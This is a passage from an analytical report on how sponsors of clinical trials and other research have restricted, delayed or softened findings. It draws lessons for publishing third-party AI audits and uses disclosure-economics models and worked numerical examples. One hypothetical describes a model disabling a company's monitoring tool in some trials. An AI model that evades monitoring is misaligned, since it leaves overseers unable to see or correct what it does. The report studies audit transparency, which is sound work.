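Of the 240 articles on trials with a restrictive agreement, 177 (74%) did not mention the agreement. This was still better than in the Danish sample, where no article disclosed the constraints on publication.

The 18 articles in the middle column are more troubling because they suggested that the authors had been free to publish, while the protocol recorded a restriction. In this sample, 25 articles suggested such freedom, so a reader who trusted them would have been wrong 72% of the time. Some of these discrepancies may have innocent explanations. The company may have agreed to better terms after the ethics committee approved the protocol, or the authors may have thought that a right to review did not count as a constraint. Kasenda and colleagues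 could not check because they did not see the final contracts, but they suggested that leaving out or contradicting a restriction may be deliberate.

METR has been much more open than most of these authors, since it told readers that OpenAI had to approve its reports. But its readers, like those of a trial report, still depend on the evaluator to describe the contract correctly. Gøtzsche and colleagues proposed making trial protocols and publication agreements public so that readers could see the clause for themselves. OpenAI's published excerpts are a partial step toward this.

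### Control through the analysis and the writing

A sponsor may not need a veto if its own staff analyse the data and write the paper. *Ghost authorship in industry-initiated randomised trials* (2007) covered 44 industry-initiated trials that the same Danish committees had approved in the same two years. None of the protocols stated that the investigators would help analyse the data, and no protocol or article explicitly stated that they would write, or had written, the manuscript.

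The study also looked for ghost authors, people who wrote the protocol, analysed the data or wrote the manuscript but were not named anywhere in the article. It found evidence of them in 33 of the 44 trials (75%, confidence interval 60% to 87%), or 40 trials if people who were thanked but should have been listed as authors are included. In 31 trials, the ghost authors were statisticians. Statisticians make many of the choices that determine what a trial appears to show, such as how to handle data from patients who dropped out, and readers did not know who had made those choices or who employed the statisticians.

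Companies can also influence an article openly, through employees named as authors. Kasenda and colleagues found that 260 of 388 articles (67%) had at least one such author. So did 14 of the 37 articles that suggested unrestricted publication rights. An employee author can argue for a different emphasis or a later submission regardless of the contract's terms. Of the 268 trials in the table above, only six had an article that correctly reported unrestricted rights and had no company employee among its authors. Investigators had sponsored five of the six.

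### How often sponsors used these rights

A clause in a protocol doesn't show that anyone enforced it. Kasenda and colleagues did not ask the investigators whether the company had actually restricted them, so they say they can't estimate how far the agreements changed articles, delayed them or prevented their publication.

Their figures do allow a rough comparison, because they included unpublished trials. They searched for articles until April 2013, more than nine years after the last protocol was approved. They found articles for 240 of the 393 trials in which the company could disapprove or review (61%), and for 28 of the 39 trials without constraints (72%). We would expect such a gap if some companies had blocked publication, but with only 39 trials in one group, a difference of this size could easily arise by chance. The comparison also leaves out the 215 trials with no readable agreement,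 of which only 120 (56%) led to an article. Company-sponsored and investigator-sponsored trials had the same publication rate, 60%. So the data are compatible with either some suppression or none.

In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) examined 200 recent industry-funded trials in leading general medical journals, all with at least one academic author. Companies took part in the data analysis in 146 of the trials, and academic authors in only 79. The team also surveyed the lead academic authors, and 80 replied. Most thought working with the company had been beneficial. Nine reported disagreements with the company, mostly over the trial's design or how to report it, and three said the company had delayed publication.

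Three delays among 80 authors is a low rate, and is evidence against the idea that sponsors routinely fight with academics over articles. However, the survey only covered trials published in top journals, so it missed investigators whose sponsors had suppressed the results. Sixty percent of the authors surveyed did not reply, and those who hoped to work with the same company again had a reason not to complain. Authors may also have had little to dispute if the company had already done the analysis.

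Some restrictions are reasonable. Kasenda and colleagues accept that a hospital in a large trial may have to hold back its own patients' results, because separate articles on small subsets could confuse readers. They think this restriction should end once the main results are out. They also accept a time-limited delay for a pending patent, but not withholding the results completely. They do not think a general reference to confidentiality can justify a restriction or a delay without further explanation. By that standard, an AI company that wants to remove "non-public information" from a report should have to explain what harm publication would do.

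### Coca-Cola's research agreements

Contracts of this kind also exist outside medicine. In *Always Read the Small Print*, Steele, Ruskin and colleagues (2019) used freedom of information requests to obtain more than 87,000 pages of documents about research that Coca-Cola had funded. The documents included five research agreements with public institutions in the United States and Canada. The team therefore had the signed contracts themselves, which the studies of trial protocols mostly lacked.

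The agreements let Coca-Cola review research before publication and gave it control over the study data, the disclosure of results and the acknowledgement of its funding. Under some of them, Coca-Cola made the final decision on whether researchers could publish anything before it had approved their final report. The company could therefore have stopped unfavourable research from appearing, but the team found no evidence in the emails it obtained that Coca-Cola had done so.

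Five agreements are too few to show how common such terms are, and a company could discourage publication by phone, leaving no email. Researchers who know the funder makes the final decision may drop an unwelcome result before anyone objects. METR left unflattering claims out of its pilot report, which suggests that this can happen even without an approval right.

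## What happened when sponsors used that control?

In four well-documented cases, a sponsor blocked, fought or delayed a finding that threatened one of its products. Approval clauses were common in trial contracts, but only one of the four sponsors relied on such a clause. The others used legal threats, control of the data or delay.

### Boots and the thyroid drugs

Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), signed a contract in May 1988 to compare Synthroid with three competing products. Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid makes too little of it. Under the contract, her data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories. The university banned such clauses and allowed sponsors 30 days to comment on a manuscript, plus 60 more if they wanted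 to file a patent application. But it did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine. Rennie (1997) described the case in *Thyroid Storm* while a deputy editor of JAMA, the medical journal that eventually published her study.

Both sides expected Synthroid to outperform the other three products. Dong's team gave each patient all four products in random order, for at least six weeks each, and measured how much hormone reached the blood and how quickly. By the end of 1990 it was clear the four products were bioequivalent, which means the body absorbs them in much the same way. Patients could therefore take a cheaper one. According to the Los Angeles Times (1997), the team estimated that Americans would save $356 million a year if half of all levothyroxine prescriptions were for generic versions.

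Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed deficiencies, including failures to follow procedures that weren't in the protocol, and complained to UCSF's chancellor. Yet its own staff had visited about three times a year to check the work. Two university investigations found only minor problems. When UCSF asked for specific allegations of unethical conduct to investigate, Boots did not respond.

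JAMA accepted the paper in November 1994 and scheduled it for January 25, 1995. Twelve days before that date, the journal received Dong's letter withdrawing it. University lawyers had earlier reassured her that such contracts had never prevented publication, but a new lawyer told her the university would not defend her and her coauthors if Boots sued. Boots was for sale, and the university feared a claim for large damages. The chemical company BASF bought Boots's drug business that March for $1.4 billion and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

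Then, in July 1995, several company employees published the UCSF results in a 16-page article that did not acknowledge the people who had done the study. They adjusted for patients' baseline hormone levels and concluded that the products were not therapeutically equivalent. Dong's team had thought this adjustment inappropriate, partly because it produced negative values for the hormone. The article's lead author was an associate editor of the journal that published it. Doctors could not read the researchers' own version of the study until almost two years later.

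The Wall Street Journal exposed the dispute in April 1996. In November, the FDA, the American drug regulator, concluded that Knoll had promoted Synthroid illegally and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block the paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997, more than six years after Boots received the results. If the team's estimate of the savings was right, the delay could have cost patients and insurers over $2 billion.

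Carter Eckert, the company's president, told the Wall Street Journal that he had "stopped a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk." The company denied threatening to sue. Knoll later apologised for blocking the paper but still rejected its conclusions. Some of its scientific objections had merit. Rennie accepted that individual patients' levels of one important hormone had differed between products, which might matter to someone switching brands. The American Thyroid Association's *The ATA Unveils New Data to FDA On Bioequivalence of Levothyroxine* shows that specialists continued to doubt the standard tests of equivalence. These were good reasons to publish a critical reply, which Knoll published in JAMA in 1997 but could have published years earlier.

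### Apotex and deferiprone

Nancy Olivieri treated children with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Many of these patients depend on blood transfusions, which cause iron to build up in their organs. The standard drug for removing the iron was burdensome to take, so Olivieri wanted to test deferiprone as an alternative. The drug company Apotex sponsored two trials. The 1993 contract, for a trial comparing deferiprone with the standard drug, let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended, as University of Toronto policy allowed. The 1995 contract, for a smaller long-term trial, had no confidentiality clause. Apotex could stop either trial at any time.

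The long-term trial had no confidentiality clause. By early 1996, deferiprone seemed to be losing its effect in 12 of 19 patients in that trial, which put them at risk of organ damage from iron. A year earlier, after the first signs of trouble, Apotex had proposed ending the yearly measurements of iron in the liver. It argued that Olivieri's own published results had shown well enough that the drug worked. She refused, and those measurements later provided the evidence of the risk.

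The chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed Olivieri to inform her patients. When she moved to do so, Apotex ended both trials on May 24, 1996, and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else about the risk. It repeated such warnings over the following years.

The threats did not keep the finding secret for long. From June 1996, some patients continued to receive the drug under a special arrangement, on condition that they knew about the risk and accepted it. Rennie reports that Olivieri presented her results at a scientific meeting, although Apotex tried to stop her, and her abstract appeared that year. In February 1997 she identified a second possible risk, that the drug might worsen scarring of the liver, and promptly told her patients and the regulators. But the threats did have an effect. Olivieri's lawyer advised her not to speak to Rennie when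 he was writing his editorial, and the dispute did not become widely known until August 1998.

Later inquiries disagreed about Olivieri's conduct. A review commissioned by the hospital in 1998 found that she had failed to report the second risk to the ethics board. She and her supporters had declined to take part because they objected to the choice of reviewer and the review's structure. *The Olivieri Report*, from a 2001 inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, rejected this finding because Apotex had already ended both trials when Olivieri identified the second risk, so she had no duty to report it to the board. The hospital's reviewer had also relied on Gideon Koren, a fellow investigator who had sent anonymous letters disparaging Olivieri and lied about it until DNA evidence identified him.

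CAUT had intervened on Olivieri's side in 1999, so readers might reasonably doubt that its inquiry was neutral. But the disagreement over her duty to report depended largely on when the trials had ended, which the documents could show. *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, by Thompson, Baird and Downie, discusses three later decisions by independent bodies and her exoneration.

Apotex called this a scientific disagreement and said it "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients." It later alleged that Olivieri had violated the trial protocols and that the liver biopsies behind her findings were needless and risky. The company won a restricted European marketing licence for deferiprone in 1999. Participants were entitled to know about a suspected risk before deciding whether to continue in a trial, even though the drug may well have been useful for some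 patients. CAUT also said that an investigator with reasonable grounds for suspecting a risk must tell participants, whether or not later studies confirm it.

The university and the hospital gave Olivieri little effective help until early 1999. During the dispute, the university was negotiating a donation from Apotex. In the spring of 1998, the two agreed in principle on $30 million, including $10 million for the university's affiliated hospitals. The university's president later lobbied Canada's prime minister against drug patent rules that would have hurt Apotex, and then apologised to his colleagues for doing so.

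### Immune Response and Remune

James Kahn of UCSF led a trial of Remune, an inactivated form of HIV meant to strengthen patients' immune response to the virus. The sponsor was the Immune Response Corporation, a small biotechnology company. The University of California maintained that its agreements gave it the right to publish. The protocol assigned the analysis to the research team, but the company held the final data.

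The trial included 2,527 patients at 77 medical centres and gave half of the patients a placebo. An independent board reviewed the results in May 1999 and found no sign that Remune slowed the disease, so the investigators stopped the trial five months early. The company's press release that month reported an antiviral effect. UCSF (2000) said some patients would have benefited from learning that the drug had failed, because they could have joined trials of other treatments.

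In January 2000 the company told the researchers that its own consultant would analyse the final data. When they objected, it offered to give them the data if they included extra analyses it specified and let it approve all publications. They refused both conditions.

The disputed analyses covered 250 patients who had given blood more often than the others. Using the method in the protocol, the team found no significant difference in the amount of virus in their blood between the Remune and placebo groups. The company wanted the article to report a steeper fall in the Remune group at time points it had chosen after the trial. With enough time points to choose from, a company can usually find one at which its drug looks better by chance.

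Kahn's team wrote the article from the data that the independent board had analysed. The team estimated that these data included 95% of the confirmed cases of disease progression that the final data would have shown. The company received the manuscript in July 2000, sent comments in August and began arbitration on September 1 to stop publication. Its claim included a demand for $7 million to $10 million in damages. Wiggin and Dana's *Disputes with Investigators over Publication of Clinical Trial Data* (2001) describes the claim as one for violating confidentiality obligations. JAMA published the article on November 1, about a year and a half after the trial ended.

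Two trade press reports from BioCentury cover the company's main complaints. *Immune Response, University of California infectious diseases news* says the company objected that the researchers left out evidence of benefit in the 250 patients. *Immune Response falls on arbitration news* says it argued that all the trial's investigators should have had a chance to review and agree on the manuscript first. That would have been a fair request in a trial with 77 sites, but according to UCSF's *University of California, San Francisco responds to inaccurate claims by company* (2000), Kahn had repeatedly asked the company for the investigators' addresses so that he could send them the manuscript, and it had refused. UCSF was a party to the dispute, so this is one side's account, though it gives specific dates.

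### Merck, Schering-Plough and the ENHANCE trial

The ENHANCE trial tested Vytorin, a pill that combines the cholesterol drug ezetimibe with simvastatin, an older generic. Merck and Schering-Plough sold Vytorin jointly. Neither company is known to have used a veto over publication. They didn't need one, because the lead investigator, John Kastelein, sent the trial data to Schering-Plough's research institute, and the companies decided when the analysis was ready.

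For two years, the trial followed 720 patients with an inherited form of high cholesterol and used ultrasound to measure the thickness of their artery walls. Vytorin cut their "bad" cholesterol by 58%, compared with 41% for simvastatin alone. But Merck/Schering-Plough Pharmaceuticals (2008) reported that artery walls thickened by 0.0111 mm on Vytorin and 0.0058 mm on simvastatin. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29), so the trial gave no evidence that the more expensive pill protected arteries better.

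The companies announced no results until January 14, 2008, more than 20 months after the last patient visit in April 2006, and they continued to promote Vytorin in the meantime. With clearance, Kastelein had told audiences at several meetings that he would present the results at a conference in late 2007. When he heard in July that the companies planned to wait for two further measures, he warned a Schering-Plough executive, "you will be seen as a company that tries to hide something." The Senate Finance Committee's *Senator Grassley asks Merck, Schering-Plough additional questions about Vytorin Study* (2008) quotes his emails.

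Doctors and the press began to ask about the delay, and a committee of the House of Representatives opened an investigation in December 2007. BioCentury's *Merck, Schering-Plough metabolic news* (2007) reports that the committee was also concerned about an alleged delay in adding the trial to the public registry. The companies had planned to change the trial's main outcome measure. According to Pink Sheet's *Vytorin trial receives House scrutiny*, the same day the committee asked them to explain the change, they announced that they would keep the original measure.

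The companies blamed the technology for the delay. In *Merck & Co., Inc., Schering-Plough Corporation Defend Handling of Vytorin Study*, they said they had to examine about 40,000 ultrasound images taken with a new method, and that nobody at either company knew which patients had received which drug until December 31, 2007. But KFF Health News' *Merck, Schering-Plough Offer Explanation for Delay in Release of Vytorin Study Results* (2008) reports that an expert had told the companies in January 2007 that the image problems were similar to those in other studies, and they continued the reanalysis anyway.

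Grassley, the senator who led the inquiry, suspected that the companies could have worked out the result without knowing who had taken which drug. That is less certain than he suggested in his letter, because pooled measurements can give hints, but a small difference between two groups is hard to detect without knowing who is in each. Even if the companies acted in good faith, the delay gave them nearly two more years of sales before doctors learned that Vytorin had not protected arteries better than simvastatin. At one pharmacy in Iowa, a month's supply of Vytorin cost $112.46, about twice as much as simvastatin.

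In 2009 the companies paid $5.4 million to cover the cost of an investigation by state attorneys general. Their new obligations included registering trials and posting the results, according to the Arizona Attorney General's *Terry Goddard Announces $5.4 Million National Settlement with Drug Companies* (2009). Fox Business' *Merck Pays $688M to Settle Investor Suit on Enhance Trial* reports that Merck later agreed to pay investors $688 million. Cardiovascular Business notes that the agreement contained no admission of wrongdoing.

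### Pressure from public funders

Some researchers report that funders other than drug companies have also tried to interfere with their trials. In *He who pays the piper calls the tune*, McCrabb, Mooney and colleagues (2021) surveyed researchers who had published trials on nutrition, physical activity, sexual health, smoking and substance use. They received responses about 104 of 208 trials. Of the 98 respondents who answered questions about suppression, 18 (18%) said that a funder had tried at least one of seven kinds of interference with their trial.

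Nine respondents reported that a funder was reluctant to see unfavourable results published, six said a funder asked them to change their conclusions, five said a funder delayed the findings until a better time, and four said a funder tried to discredit members of the research team. These are reports of pressure rather than successful censorship, and respondents were not asked what "reluctance" involved.

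Government agencies whose main work was not research had the highest rate of reported interference, at 28% of the trials they funded, compared with 19% for dedicated government research agencies. No one with an industry-funded trial reported interference, but the sample was too small to compare funders reliably. The survey shows that interference can happen in publicly funded trials, but it doesn't show that companies interfere less.

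The overall rate is also uncertain. It would be 9% if none of the researchers who didn't respond had experienced interference, and 59% if all of them had. McCrabb and colleagues think 18% is probably too low, because some researchers would fear repercussions from reporting interference. But researchers with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

Earlier surveys suggest that the problem is not unusual. In a 2006 survey of Australian public health researchers, 21% of respondents said a government funder had suppressed their work at least once in the previous five and a half years. McCrabb and colleagues also cite a British inquiry which found that the Department of Health had deliberately delayed key findings, so Parliament decided whether to set a minimum price for alcohol without them. Publicly funding AI evaluators would make them less dependent on AI companies, but a ministry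 that had promoted or bought a model might not welcome a bad result either.

### Which powers did the damage

| Case | Publication terms | What held back the finding | Wait for publication or public release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong | Sponsor's written consent required | Years of complaints, then the approval clause and the university's refusal to defend the authors | More than six years |
| Olivieri | No confidentiality clause in the trial that revealed the first risk | Legal threats and the sudden end of the trials | Months for specialists, about two years for the general public |
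| Kahn | University claimed a right to publish | The company's refusal to release the final data | About a year and a half |
| ENHANCE | No veto known | The companies' control of the data and the timetable | More than 20 months |

The approval clause caused only part of the delay to Dong's paper. Her team didn't submit it to JAMA until April 1994, more than three years after Boots had received the results, and much of that time was spent answering complaints. The clause then delayed the paper for another 27 months, largely because the university would not support the team. Rennie doubted that Boots would have sued if the university had supported them, because of the bad publicity. Without the clause, the paper would probably have appeared in January 1995, but Boots could still have spent the previous four years attacking it.

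Better contract terms would have helped Olivieri even less, since Apotex threatened her over a finding from a trial with no confidentiality clause. A lawsuit is expensive even for a researcher who is likely to win. Olivieri could withstand the threats partly because a doctors' mutual defence organisation gave her substantial legal support. An AI evaluator with a firm right to publish might need similar support.

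Kahn could publish because his team already had the interim data when Immune Response withheld the rest. If the company had held all the data, a right to publish would have helped him little. An evaluator whose test records belong to the AI company faces the same risk.

In the ENHANCE trial, the sponsor could delay publication without forbidding it, because a sponsor that decides when the data are good enough can always order another check, and each check may be defensible by itself. Some contracts explicitly allow delay. Rennie cites a study of university-industry research centres in which 53% of agreements allowed the sponsor to delay publication and 35% allowed it to delete information.

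Leading medical journals adopted a joint policy on sponsor control in 2001, after the disputes over Dong, Olivieri and Kahn.

### Suppression that nobody hears about

We know about these cases because the suppression eventually failed. Dong, Olivieri and Kahn all refused to give way, and Kastelein complained in emails that Senate staff later obtained. If a researcher accepts a sponsor's refusal and moves on, there is usually no lawsuit or newspaper story, and readers don't know that an article is missing. The survey by McCrabb and colleagues has the same gap, because it found researchers through their published trials.

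We therefore can't tell from the known cases how often sponsors suppress findings or which method they use most. These cases probably overrepresent legal battles and underrepresent polite requests that researchers accept. Researchers also abandon plenty of papers because they run out of time or think the results are dull, so a missing study wasn't necessarily suppressed.

A survey of 2,100 life scientists, published in the same issue of JAMA as Dong's paper, gives some idea of the less publicized cases. Almost 20% had delayed publishing results by more than six months, and 28% of those, or about 5% of everyone surveyed, said one reason was to slow the spread of undesired results. Rennie noted that it was unclear from the figures whether the sponsors or the scientists themselves had wanted the delay.

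## How does control over release distort what readers conclude?

When a company blocks a report, readers lose its findings and may also misjudge the reports that remain. If most of the missing reports are unfavourable, the published ones make companies look safer than they are. How wrong readers are depends on how many findings are missing and whether readers know that any are.

### Four ways to lose a finding

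A report may never appear, in which case readers get none of its findings. This can also be the easiest loss to detect, because anyone who knows the audit took place can notice that the report is missing.

A report may also appear with a finding removed or softened. For instance, a finding that a model disabled the company's monitoring tool in 12 of 40 trials could become "occasional interference with monitoring". Readers who already have a report have no reason to look for another version.

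Some findings come out too late to be useful. Suppose evaluators finish 100 audits in January, and the companies release the 80 favourable reports at once but hold the 20 unfavourable ones for six months. Anyone who reads the reports in March sees only good results. The rest come out in July, but by then some of the companies will have replaced the audited models.

An evaluator may also leave a finding out because it expects the company to object, as METR admitted doing to some extent in its 2026 pilot. This kind of omission is the hardest to detect because the company hasn't vetoed or cut anything, and the finding may never have appeared in a draft.

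### A worked example with 200 companies

Suppose evaluators audit 100 AI companies and find a serious problem at 20 of them. The companies can veto publication, and they block 15 of the 20 unfavourable reports. Readers see 85 reports, of which 5 describe a problem, so they put the problem rate at about 6%, when the true rate among the audited companies is 20%.

The example assumes that evaluators make no errors, that a company either has a serious problem or doesn't, and that companies veto only unfavourable reports. It also assumes that the 100 unaudited companies have problems at the same rate as the audited ones, so 20 of them have a problem too.

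Suppose a reader is assessing a company with no published report. If audits are secret, this company could be one of the 100 that nobody audited or one of the 15 that used a veto. Of these 115 companies, 35 have a problem, so the probability that this one does is about 30%. A careful reader would be a little more suspicious of it than of an average company. If a company that used its veto had published its unfavourable report instead, the reader would have been certain of the problem, so the veto helped the company considerably. The veto also harms the 80 sound companies that nobody audited, because readers now suspect them more than they deserve.

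Registration would make each audit's existence public before anyone knew the result. Readers could then tell the 15 companies with a missing report from the 100 that had no audit, and every missing report would mean the audit had found a problem. In practice, companies would probably also withhold a few clean reports, for instance to protect trade secrets. If they withheld 4, then 15 of the 19 missing reports, or 79%, would mean a problem.

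| Group of companies | Number | With a serious problem | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All audited companies | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Companies with a published report | 85 | 5 | 6% |
| Companies without a report, if audits are secret | 115 | 35 | 30% |
| Audited companies without a report, if audits are registered | 15 | 15 | 100% |
| The same, if companies also withhold 4 clean reports | 19 | 15 | 79% |

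A veto hides more when audits are rare. If evaluators audit 20 of the 200 companies and vetoes stop 3 of the 4 unfavourable reports, the probability that a company without a report has a problem is 39 in 183, or 21%. The rate for all companies is 20%, so readers learn almost nothing from a missing report. If evaluators audit 180 companies and vetoes stop 27 of the 36 unfavourable reports, the probability rises to 31 in 47, or 66%.

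Real evaluators make errors. Suppose they also raise false alarms at 8 of the 80 sound companies, and vetoes stop 6 of those 8 reports. Even with registration, only 15 of the 21 missing reports (71%) would then reflect a real problem, and any company with a missing report could claim that its report was one of the six false alarms. Careful companies may also be more likely to agree to an audit. If, as a result, 30 of the 100 unaudited companies have a problem, the 30% in the table becomes 39%.

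Registering the audits wouldn't help readers detect softened findings. Suppose the companies, instead of vetoing 15 reports, have them reworded so that the problems sound minor. All 100 registered audits then have published reports, and the problem rate seems to be 5%.

### Why silence should count as bad news

Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows more about a product than buyers do. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses the example of a seller with boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave a box unlabelled or label it vaguely but may not lie, and buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label,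 they conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

The same reasoning applies when everyone knows that an AI company has received an audit report. A company with a clean report wants readers to see it, so if a company doesn't publish its report, readers can infer that the report isn't clean.

When results come in degrees, the argument works in steps, a process economists call unravelling. Smith explains it with students' grades in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, but the same steps apply to audit scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Suppose that at first only companies with scores above 90 publish. The silent companies then have an average score of 45, and readers treat each of them as a 45. Every silent company above 45 would therefore do better by publishing. Once those companies publish, the average among the rest falls to 22.5,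 which gives the companies above 22.5 a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst company has nothing to gain from publishing.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide data about a product but can't misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism" and assumes that any hidden data are very unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom noted that this works only if the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something, which in effect means being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

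Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then picks the most favourable ones, and a sensible buyer assumes that the facts he left out are no better than the worst one he reported. A reader should treat a short summary of a long evaluation the same way if the company helped choose its contents.

Grossman's argument covers only true statements that anyone can easily check. An evaluator's report may meet that condition when the evaluator controls the text. If the company can soften the wording, a report may be reassuring because the company is sound or because the company edited it, and readers have no simple rule for telling which.

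### When readers don't know whether there was an audit

In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers sometimes withhold news even when releasing it would not affect the company's future earnings. In the explanation Smith teaches, some managers have no news and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one of them.

Audit scores show how well this works. Suppose again that scores would be spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that readers can't tell which companies have had an audit. Let *p* be the share of companies without one. Audited companies with a score below some threshold *T* stay silent, and the others publish. For a silent company, readers estimate the average score across the unaudited companies, which would score 50 on average, and the audited companies below *T*, which score *T*/2 on average:

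estimate = [50*p* + (1 − *p*)(*T*/100)(*T*/2)] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(*T*/100)]

A company that scores exactly *T* does equally well by publishing or staying silent, so *T* must equal the score readers assume for a silent company. If half the companies have had no audit, *T* is about 41. A company with a score of 35 therefore stays silent, and readers treat it as a 41. If 90% have had no audit, *T* rises to about 49, and almost every audited company with a below-average score stays silent. If only 10% have had no audit, *T* falls to about 24. When every company has had an audit and readers know it, *T* is zero and every company publishes, as in Grossman's result.

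This is why secrecy about audits was so useful to the 15 companies with a veto in the first example. Readers could not tell them apart from the 100 unaudited companies. Silent exit has the same effect. Smith suggests that Dye's model may suit drug trials, because results arrive at unknown times and investors may not know whether a company has any yet.

Readers may also know that an audit took place but not how much evidence it produced. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) gives the example of a trading record of unknown length. Someone with several bad years can leave them out and pretend the record is shorter. Similarly, if an evaluator ran ten tests and the published report describes seven, readers can't infer anything from the missing three unless they know there were ten. To solve this problem, a register would have to state what each audit was going to measure as well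 as which companies were audited.

Publication can also hurt a company with good news. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that when disclosure has a cost, companies withhold news that falls below some threshold. For an AI company, the cost might be the loss of a trade secret that the report would reveal. A company with a fairly good report might therefore withhold it, as the owners of the 4 clean reports may have done in the example. Companies with bad reports can give the same reason for withholding theirs.

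All of these models assume that readers think about what they haven't seen, but *The Dog that Did Not Bark* examines what happens when investors don't. In its model, if share prices don't fully reflect a company's silence, the market treats it as better news than it is, and companies feel less pressure to disclose. A reader makes the same mistake by looking only at the 85 published reports and concluding that 6% of AI companies have a serious problem.

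### How much was missing from the antidepressant trials

Researchers can rarely measure this kind of distortion, because they would need the missing results. Drug trials are an exception, because the FDA receives the results of all mid- and late-stage trials of a drug up for approval, published or not. Researchers can compare its reviews with the articles doctors read.

Turner and colleagues made this comparison in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with more than 12,000 patients. *Reporting bias in medical research*, a review that found selective reporting in treatments for 40 conditions, gives the counts:

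| What happened to the trial | FDA judged it positive | FDA judged it negative or questionable |
|---|---|---|
| Published as positive | 37 | 11 |
| Published as negative | 0 | 3 |
| Not published | 1 | 22 |
| Total | 38 | 36 |

By the FDA's account, 51% of the trials were positive. A doctor who read the journals would have found that 94% were. The share of trials that failed to show a clear benefit seemed to be 6% when it was really 49%. (The published reports in the invented example also had a problem rate of 6%, but this is a coincidence.)

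Non-publication explains only part of the gap. Even with 22 unfavourable trials unpublished, 27% of the published trials would have been unfavourable if the other 14 had been reported accurately. Presenting 11 of those 14 as favourable reduced the figure to 6%. By this calculation, presentation accounts for half of the gap, or about a third if we calculate its effect before that of non-publication. Publishing every trial with the same favourable presentation would therefore still have left doctors with a misleading picture.

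The drugs also looked more effective than they were. Their benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations of patients' scores on a depression scale in the journal articles, but 0.31 in the FDA's data. The published benefit was therefore 32% larger overall, and between 11% and 69% larger for individual drugs.

Because the exaggeration was uneven, it also distorted comparisons between the drugs. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the share of trials with unpublished results ranged from none for fluoxetine (Prozac) to 60% for sertraline and 67% for bupropion. Uneven use of vetoes could similarly distort comparisons between AI companies. If one company publishes every audit and its competitor publishes only the favorable ones, the more open company may look less safe even if its models are better.

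Many of the "unpublished" trials had appeared in some form. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* found that only 9 of the 74 trials were completely unpublished. Another 23 appeared only in articles that combined the results of several trials. Just 12% of such articles addressed the original question of whether the drug worked better than a placebo, and only 5% reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. One trial of duloxetine appeared in 44 of them. A sponsor could truthfully say that these trials' data were in print, but a doctor would have struggled to find out that a particular trial had failed. An average score could hide an AI model's bad result on one test in much the same way.

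*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* added 31 trials of newer antidepressants to an earlier set, for a total of 105, and tracked how the unfavourable results were reported. The FDA judged 52 of the trials negative or questionable, and 25 of these led to an article. Ten of the 25 articles reported positive results because their authors left out unfavourable outcomes or swapped the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five had an abstract that presented the treatment as effective. That left 10 plainly unfavourable articles among 77, or 13%, although about half of the trials had negative or questionable results.

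Reporting has since improved. In a follow-up, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) looked at 30 trials of four antidepressants approved between 2008 and 2013. Authors accurately reported 7 of the 15 unfavourable trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the team's updated count. The exaggeration of the benefit fell from 0.10 to 0.05, and it almost vanished when the team included only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. But of the other eight unfavourable trials, six were unpublished and two appeared only in a pooled article, which used a different method to handle patients who dropped out and so turned two failed trials into one significant result. Public trial registration may explain part of the improvement.

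The 2008 study compared results with articles and did not examine the contracts, so its figures measure the combined effect of everyone who influenced what doctors read. It could not determine whether the authors and sponsors had failed to submit articles or the journals had rejected them. A company also doesn't need a veto to leave its own trial unpublished, so it would be wrong to blame these distortions on contract clauses. Journals don't decide which AI audits appear, which is reason enough not to use the 32% to estimate how a company's veto would affect them.

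### Company-funded trials and other trials

Antidepressants could be an unusually bad case, since their benefits are modest and many trials fail. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has looked more broadly at whether company-funded research favours the company's product more often than other research does. The 2017 edition of this review, by Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials. Its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

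*Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that the 2012 edition combined 48 studies and found that industry-funded research was 1.32 times as likely to report a positive outcome (confidence interval 1.21 to 1.44). If 50 of 100 independently funded trials were positive, we would expect about 66 of 100 industry-funded ones to be.

One possible explanation was that the conclusions in industry-funded articles went beyond what their data justified. Industry-funded and other articles did not differ on standard measures of risk of bias, so a reader who checked only the trial's methods would have missed the difference. An AI audit could have the same weakness if its tests were sound but its summary was too favorable.

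The review doesn't isolate the effect of contract clauses. A company may fund trials mainly of drugs it expects to succeed, or compare its drug with a weak alternative, and either practice would produce more positive results even if every investigator were free to publish. Some industry-funded investigators did have that freedom, and some trials with other funders had restrictions. To measure a veto's effect, researchers would need trials that differed only in the clause. The Swiss, German and Canadian protocols came closest, but too few of those trials were free of constraints to settle the question.

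### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

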